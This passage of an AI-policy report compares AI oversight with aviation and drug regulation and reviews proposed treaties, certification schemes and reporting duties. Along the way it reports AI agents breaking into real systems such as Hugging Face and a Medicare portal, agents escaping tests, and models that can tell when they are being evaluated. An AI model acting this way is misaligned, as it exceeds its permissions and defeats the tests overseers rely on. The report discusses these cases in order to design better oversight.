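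The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. Boeing had also presented the MAX as a variant of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, so the MAX did not have to meet every newer requirement. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

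In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other regulators did not wait for the FAA:

| Date | Who grounded the MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others |
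| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 11 March 2019 the FAA was still telling airlines that the Boeing 737 MAX was airworthy. It allowed the plane to return to service in November 2020, while the EU waited until January 2021 and China until December 2021.

AI regulators would face the same temptation to delegate, because developers know their models best and employ most of the people who can test them. Judging by the MAX, the regulator should at least decide itself which parts of a system are critical. It should also be wary of treating a new product as a variant of an existing one, as when DeepSeek's R1 shared V3's entry in China's registry. A country should keep the power to suspend a foreign product without waiting for the regulator that approved it to act, since that regulator has its own reputation to protect.

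### Why accident investigators don't assign blame

Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) travels to the crash site, reads flight logs and maintenance records, and interviews staff. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the NTSB has no power to regulate, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to turn its findings into rules. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue an airline, but they have to build their own case.

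People are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't be used to punish them. Keeping investigators separate from the regulator also keeps the regulator from judging its own work. If the FAA alone had investigated the MAX, it would have had to decide whether it had been wrong to certify the plane. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

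AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. Under the EU's rules, providers investigate their own incidents, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Volunteers and researchers have built public databases of AI failures, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that these databases lack investigators like aviation's. Much of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 therefore comes from the companies responsible. An investigation board with access to logs could have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the testing firm Irregular together, and might have found sooner that several of the incidents began in the same faulty scenario.

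Under aviation rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may take part. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, and American investigators would have helped obtain the company's records.

An AI board would also need reports of near misses because an escaped agent, unlike a plane crash, may leave no visible damage. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about their own errors. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Similar protection might have encouraged someone at OpenAI to report the unapproved internet access in May.

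### How a medicine reaches the market

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. Trials usually have three phases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and its partners calculated the percentages in the table from drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

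| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | What dose is safe? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does the drug seem to work? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000, sometimes far more | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 58% |
| FDA review | No new trial | Is the evidence good enough? | 91% |

Multiplying the shares gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will reach the market:

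0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

The successful 8% took about ten and a half years on average from the start of phase 1. Estimates of the cost per approved drug range from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion, depending partly on how researchers count failed drugs and the cost of capital.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Before a trial, it agrees with FDA staff on an endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked. For a cancer drug, this might be survival. Survival takes years to measure, so the FDA sometimes accepts a quicker surrogate endpoint, such as a smaller tumour, even though it may not predict whether patients live longer.

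After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects from doctors and companies and searches health records for patterns. It can also seek a recall, but the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's powers and record are much weaker at this stage. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate until they get approval, and that reason largely disappears afterwards.

### Why approval arose and what it still misses

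American drug approval grew out of disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, but a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that law. From 1957, companies in dozens of countries sold it as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Even so, Salvador notes that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. The company seeking approval had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called testing. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work, gave the FDA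 more time and put human trials under its supervision.

This history is relevant to the dispute over AI models in internal use. Thalidomide harmed Americans before approval, during supposed research, and Congress concluded that the regulator had to control drug trials as well as sales. A law that checked AI models only at release would leave the same gap that Congress closed in 1962. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal from 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before the systems it covers are "used or deployed", which could include internal use.

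Governments sometimes introduce approval requirements without a catastrophe prompting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that aviation leaders supported the 1926 American law that introduced some certification, because they thought aviation could not reach its full commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety standards.

Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, shows that even large trials can miss a drug's harms. The FDA approved it in 1999. A trial published the next year found that patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a three-year trial with about 2,600 people. Patients taking Vioxx in that trial had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on a placebo.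 If that difference applied to a million people taking the drug for a year, there would be 7,200 extra cases.

If *n* people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 people can therefore miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

### What would a trial, an endpoint and a certified design be for AI?

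The same arithmetic applies to AI. Anthropic found six intrusions into real systems among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a trial of 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of finding nothing:

(1 − 1/23,500)^3,000 ≈ 0.88

Computers can run more tests on an AI model than doctors can recruit patients for a drug trial, so regulators could ask for larger samples for AI than for drugs. But more tests help only if they resemble the conditions in which the model will fail.

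OpenAI published something close to a clinical trial in January 2024. It asked 100 people, half of them biology experts and half students, to work on tasks involved in making a biological threat. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. Those with the model scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model with this result would be allowed if a regulator had to prove danger, but the result would do little to show that the model is safe if the developer had to prove it, because a trial of 100 people could easily miss a real effect.

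That study used the quality of written answers as a surrogate endpoint, because it would have been unethical to let participants make the pathogen. Other dangers allow more direct endpoints, such as whether an agent can break out of a sealed network. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) notes that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. A regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities has a smaller task than judging every use of a model. It only has to judge whether the model can cause certain kinds of severe harm, though the list of harms may be incomplete.

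The certified design should include the model's weights, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the amount of computation it may spend on reasoning. Certifying the weights alone would not be enough, because the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion could be far less prone to such attacks when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A significant change to any part of the design would need a new review. Developers should probably be able to make urgent fixes at once and have them reviewed afterwards, or the certificate would discourage them from repairing a weak safeguard.

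Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then. If a model behaves better when tested, an approval test would be misleading. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way by detecting emissions tests and cutting their pollution until the test was over. European regulators responded by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use and to keep monitoring the model after release.

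### Do researchers want an FDA for AI?

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier models badly, because it is hard to say what the product is and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the worst harms. Risks can also spread from one system to another, and many different companies and users shape what a model does. But they don't rule out approval permanently, because they think better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these problems.

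When asked whether AI needs an FDA, many of the experts gathered by the AI Now Institute answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute finds that FDA methods transfer best to finished applications, such as a diagnostic tool, because a regulator can test whether the tool works. It warns that the problems of applying these methods to general-purpose models may be intractable, because nobody can list the models' uses in advance. The institute also values approval for the information it produces. Drug companies learned much more about their own products because the FDA required evidence before allowing sales.

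Moving approval to applications would help with faulty medical or hiring tools but not much with dangerous capabilities. A person can ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen even if no application was approved for that use, and the prototype that entered Hugging Face was not part of any finished product. For these dangers, Carpenter and Ezell's proposal to improve the tests first is more useful.

Salvador is more optimistic about approving the models themselves. He argues that there are few frontier models and developers already build them in stages that resemble aircraft development. Under his plan, a developer would need authorisation before any training run above a compute threshold. The regulator would write the safety requirements during training and check the results before release. The plan would cover prototypes that the company never intended to sell. But he admits that a firm could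 still use a model internally without permission, and that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements.

### The objections of cost, delay and capture

Hinton said that persuading the FDA to approve a drug costs a company about a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026). The leading AI developers could afford that, but a new competitor might not. Approval could therefore protect the companies it is meant to restrain, as the AI Now Institute says has happened in the drug industry. Salvador proposes exempting models below a compute threshold and, if necessary, subsidising smaller applicants. A model below the threshold could still be dangerous, so the exemption would need exceptions.

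Delay is a more serious problem, because a ten-year trial would outlast many generations of models. Waiting also harms people who would benefit from the product, such as those defending computer networks. But medical approval can be quick in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their covid-19 vaccine on people in spring 2020, ran overlapping phases and enrolled about 44,000 people in the final trial. The FDA authorised emergency use that December, three weeks after the companies applied. The final trial, however, had a clear endpoint, which was whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. An AI regulator that hurried without an equally clear endpoint would mostly be guessing.

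A regulator can also become too close to the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. Fees cover closer to half of the agency's whole budget, so the 65% figure probably describes drug review. Staff also move between the agency and the companies. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator would also depend on the industry for equipment if it had to rent computing power for its tests from Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

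Funding reviews from taxes and publishing the evidence behind decisions would reduce this risk but not remove it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about political control and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. FINRA can pay its specialists well because the brokers fund it, but this again raises the problem of dependence on industry. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, sees some merit in making laboratories evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had passed,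 which is a question for all of these proposals.

### Which parts would transfer best?

Independent incident investigation is the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe. Investigators start with an event that has already happened, whether or not the model was on the market. An investigative body can also be small, as the NTSB has only about 400 employees. An AI board would need a legal right to see logs, including those of contractors, and it might have to withhold details that would help attackers. The main weakness of investigation is that its lessons come only after an event. This was tolerable for the intrusions of 2026, which did limited damage, but would not be for an epidemic.

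Staged release would also work fairly well for hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given powerful models to small groups before releasing them to the public, though partly at the government's request. A law could require evidence from each stage before the next begins, as in drug trials. For models with published weights, all the stages would have to come before publication, because the developer can't return to an earlier stage afterwards.

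Shifting the burden of proof to developers would change their behaviour most, but it is the hardest part of aviation and drug regulation to copy while nobody agrees on what results would count as proof. A general duty to prove that a model is safe would lead to either impossible demands or mere paperwork. Developers can already offer a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in using safety cases to justify release. A regulator could begin by requiring proof of narrower claims that outsiders can check. For example, a company could have to prove that a test environment has no route to the internet and that its monitoring is switched on before running a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

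## What new international institutions have been proposed, and could they work?

No existing international body can order a developer to stop work on a dangerous model, or inspect its laboratory to check that it has stopped. Researchers have proposed many bodies that could, and two surveys from 2023 cover most of the proposals. Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible institutions and the obstacles each would face. The legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature and grouped the proposals into seven models, from scientific panels to emergency response.

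The proposals differ mainly in what the new body would do. The mildest would establish a scientific consensus on what models can do. Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI for this purpose, and the UN's scientific panel now has roughly the same task. Other proposed bodies would set standards and certify that countries meet them. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an inspection agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Whoever controls AI hardware would report its use to the agency. The agency would agree limits on computation with its members and lower them as algorithms improved.

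Joint research is another option. Ho and colleagues suggested an AI Safety Project to develop protective methods and a Frontier AI Collaborative to acquire advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. They warned that developers might not give the safety project enough access to their models. The most drastic proposals would prohibit certain AI development.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

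*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit governments, much as the UN's aviation agency does. The organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify each country whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would still deal with the developers, so no foreign inspector would need to see OpenAI's model weights. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

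Certified countries would enforce the rules through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Governments often leave such sanctions to others because they cost their own businesses money. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that a country that didn't impose them could lose its own certificate.

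One model for the proposed institutions is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It can't fine anyone, but banks elsewhere become more cautious about customers in listed countries, so governments work hard to get off the lists.

The import ban would be difficult to apply as written. A customs officer can see where a gearbox came from but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. A ban limited to chips, cloud computing and hosted models would be easier to enforce.

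The bigger problem is that if the United States failed certification, the other members would have to give up the leading American models, which could hurt them more than it hurt the United States. The United States might fail today if the standards required developers to report escaped models. As with aviation bans, certification would work better against a smaller country, such as one that tried to attract developers with lax rules.

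Trager and colleagues suggested that a few countries could start the system and admit others later. They wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, but no such organisation exists three years after the Bletchley summit.

### A treaty that stops most large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to do so safely.

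The draft's main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical or driving systems |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |

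The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, many of which have published weights, but could not improve them much.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the largest undeclared cluster, running at full speed, would reach the banned level only after:

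10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Before a training run in the middle band, inspectors would see all the training code and data, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission or demand changes. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's behaviour looked worrying. Inspectors could not take data away. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

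The draft also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to last for as long as advanced AI remains catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades. Governments might lift them after years of successful research on AI control, once there was a well-monitored global project to develop the technology. A country that withdrew before then would lose the right, reserved for members, to own or operate chips that might produce superintelligence if unsupervised. It could also face sanctions and, if it seemed to be working on superintelligence, stronger action to disrupt the work.

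The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, the draft's limits on training would no longer be enough, by its own reasoning.

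### One laboratory with exclusive rights

Another way to end the race between developers is to allow only one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Member states would jointly run a highly secure laboratory, forbid everyone else to develop advanced AI and share the benefits. Companies could still build systems for particular tasks.

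A laboratory with no competitors could postpone a risky test or spend an extra year on a safeguard without losing customers. It would also give inspectors a single place to watch. But its exclusive rights would require governments to ban similar work everywhere else, and enforcing that ban would take nearly all the chip monitoring in the MIRI draft. Hausenloy and his co-authors say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

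Supporters of joint research often mention CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN is a good precedent for sharing the cost of expensive equipment, but it publishes its results and has no power to close other countries' accelerators. An exclusive AI laboratory would have to keep its most important work secret, even from many of the governments paying for it.

Concentrating the work in one laboratory would give thieves and spies a single target and leave no rival with comparable models to check the consortium's claims. Member states would also have to agree on who could use a model that gave its owner a military advantage. Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, tied votes to investment, which initially gave the United States a majority. Similar voting rules might persuade the United States to join an AI laboratory, but they would give China a reason to stay out.

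### How could anyone check compliance?

All three plans depend on verification, though certification could rely more on national regulators. The main methods have different blind spots.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they should be | Smuggled chips, unregistered older chips and what any chip is doing | Feasible for new sales, much harder for chips already sold |
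| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Undeclared sites, and some misuse at declared ones | Inspectors could count chips now, but methods for checking their use are immature |
| Reports from cloud providers | Customers who rent a lot of computing power | Developers with their own data centres and customers who hide their identity | Providers have billing records, but there is no common international reporting system |
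| Intelligence | Large secret sites and suspicious purchases | Small sites, and the purpose of some large ones | Already in use, though agencies share little |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and attempts to deceive inspectors | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Legal protection exists in only a few places |

Some chip tracking may come from export controls before any treaty exists. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced by US Senator Tom Cotton. It would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced chips, which could include regular location checks with a server, and to report credible signs of diversion. CSIS asks whether such technology can replace enforcement by officials. A location check could show that a chip had left the approved country but not what it was computing, and someone would still have to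 investigate.

American licences for chip sales to China already require exporters to identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that checking the intentions of users inside China is "structurally very difficult". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the bureau that enforces these controls is chronically understaffed and mostly punishes violations after the fact. An international agency whose inspectors had a treaty right to enter data centres would have better access, but it would need far more specialists than the bureau has.

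Checking what chips do is technically harder than counting them. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could require slow network cables at sites that only run models. Scher and colleagues concede that today's remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. Until engineers fix these flaws, inspectors would have to stay at the sites permanently or the chips would have to be switched off.

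### Calls for limits in 2025 and 2026

While these designs remained proposals, a growing number of people asked governments to set some limit on AI, even if they disagreed about what it should be. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with effective enforcement. It gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the red lines. No such agreement existed in early December 2026.

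A month after the red lines appeal, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. Tens of thousands of people signed it.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a slowdown rather than a halt. He was alarmed by faster AI progress and by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

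Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to adopt the first part whatever its competitors did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the evaluators had started work and called for legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

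Embedded evaluators could see how a company runs its tests, much as resident inspectors observe a nuclear plant. But Anthropic's voluntary promise does not give a public authority the same access. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was already winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A common limit could help the leader keep its position, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limit but doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

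In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for linked national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

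Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers would therefore promise not to train a model that scored below a set floor. Unlike a compute threshold, this floor would not become easier to evade as algorithms grew more efficient.

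Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that a limit based on perplexity would have serious weaknesses. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Phoenix's *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed-Limit Idea* (2026) reports his figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on a general capability index, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

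The measure is also easy to game, because a company can change its training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

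Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to Phoenix, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would combine perplexity with measures of how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

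Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not name such a party. Auditors would need to see training data and methods that companies guard closely, so the proposal has much the same access problem as a treaty. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), his commentary on OpenAI's article, the education researcher Stephen Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as OpenAI has not published a number that it promises not to exceed.

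### Would the United States and China join, and keep their word?

A government could sign a treaty and keep developing AI in secret. The best reply is that inspectors only need to make a secret project so slow or conspicuous that other countries can respond before it succeeds, which doesn't require finding every chip. That is plausible while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A country that openly broke the agreement would be harder to stop. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers could keep discovering better methods while a limit prevented their use, so anyone who then abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They answer that the delay would still be worthwhile unless the later acceleration outweighed the time gained.

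Critics also fear that these institutions would give too much power to too few people. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, and at first no other country could. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. This is a serious argument for restraint, but it doesn't justify letting two governments decide for everyone else. Trager and colleagues' plan is better on this point because its board would include outside experts and countries without frontier developers, although such a board might act more slowly.

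Neither the United States nor China has much incentive to accept strict limits. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027. An American president who believes this may prefer to keep racing, and China's leaders may suspect that a freeze would keep their country permanently behind. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They reply that being first has no value if the winner loses control of the technology, and that governments could begin with modest steps and add stricter ones as concern grows. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September is one such modest step. But Amodei's plan would keep American export controls in place during any cooperation, which makes it easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

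The falling amount of computation needed for a given ability may be the most difficult problem, because it would weaken a treaty even if every government obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10^24 operations today would then fall to the draft's unmonitored level in just over four years:

10^24 ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10^22

A treaty can allow its computing thresholds to be lowered. One proposal described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. But each reduction would bring more harmless computing under control, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The MIRI draft therefore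 restricts research as well as chips. In the United States, a ban on publishing new algorithms would face the same First Amendment objections as a ban on publishing models. It would also be hard to enforce by interviewing and tracking human researchers, as the draft proposes, once AI systems do much of the research.

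## Who could act, and how fast, if one model proved dangerous?

Suppose an American developer with $60 billion in annual turnover trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model internally for two months. On 3 May 2027 they discover it has entered another company's systems and copied private data, but injured nobody. In June the developer starts selling access worldwide, and in September it publishes the weights. New York's RAISE Act will be in force by then. Assume that no other law has changed since early December 2026 and that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

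The model used 20 times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and twice the compute threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The developer's revenue is also far above the $500 million threshold in California and New York.

### Two months of internal use

The European Commission should be the first authority to hear of the model. If training runs at a steady pace for 100 days, it reaches the EU threshold on the fifth day:

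10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^26) × 100 = 5

The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. That period arguably began before training, because the developer already knew how large the run would be.

It is disputed whether this duty applies to a model that the developer has not yet decided to sell. In March, the developer could call the model a research project and say nothing. Because sales begin in June, the Commission could later argue that the AI Act had applied all along. No court has ruled on who would be right.

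Two months of internal use could fall entirely between two of the quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's new AI office must agree to it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*.

New York also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* does not allow the office to reject a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

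At this stage, the developer doesn't have to notify the US federal government, Britain or China. It could also argue that South Korea's law doesn't apply yet, because the law covers companies that both develop and provide AI.

Only the EU's AI Office could insist on testing the model, and the developer would probably contest that. American and British testers could test it only if the developer agreed. The US Commerce Department could send an "is-informed" letter barring foreign staff from the model, but American staff could keep using it. California and New York could punish the developer if it broke its own safety framework, which has to cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company.

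### The intrusion

The reporting deadlines range from one day to 15. If the developer understands on 3 May what has happened, its reports would be due on these dates:

- South Korea: 4 May (24 hours)
- New York: 6 May (72 hours)
- EU: 8 May (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code)
- California: 18 May (15 days)

The developer might not have to meet any of these deadlines. The Hugging Face attack did not meet California's threshold, and New York's amended law follows California's closely. South Korea's law requires a significant impact and may not cover an unreleased model. The EU deadline is the most likely to apply, but it depends on a voluntary code and on the disputed view that the AI Act covers the model before its sale. No federal law clearly requires a report, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that the developer need not tell any American authority.

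The victim may have a clearer duty to report the intrusion. If it is based in the EU and has lost personal data, it normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. But it has to notice the intrusion first, and two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026 had not noticed.

If the AI Office did learn of the intrusion, it would know what to ask. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the office's first requests to its scientific panel on 9 October. One topic was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The office could then demand access to the model. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers the technical means of access, the choice of outside experts and the steps that lead to a fine. The Commission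 has not publicly used any of these powers.

California's attorney general could sue under older laws, but he took nearly four months to sue in OpenAI's case. The Commerce Department could again send a letter within hours, but someone would have to tell it about the intrusion. State officials could do that, since California's SB 53 and New York's law both let them pass incident reports to the federal government. Washington could then warn Beijing through their planned incident channel. Britain's AI Security Institute could only offer to help.

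### Worldwide sale

Many more duties apply once the developer sells access. California and New York law require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had no duty to report the intrusion could therefore still break the law by claiming in June that its controls had never failed.

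In South Korea, the developer must send safety documentation to the science ministry within three months of determining that the model qualifies. In China, the developer would have to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The US government can ask for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to trusted partners, but the developer may decline.

Taking part in the federal review might not protect the developer from a later order. A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. Commerce's letter arrived three days after the launch. In a letter that June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether Commerce intended to send equivalent orders to other developers.

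Several authorities could now stop sales in their own markets. The European Commission could restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, South Korea's ministry could order the developer to stop a violation, and China could refuse registration or block the service. Britain has no comparable power under an AI law. In the United States, the Commerce Department could require a licence for foreign users, and the developer might shut the model down everywhere, as Anthropic did.

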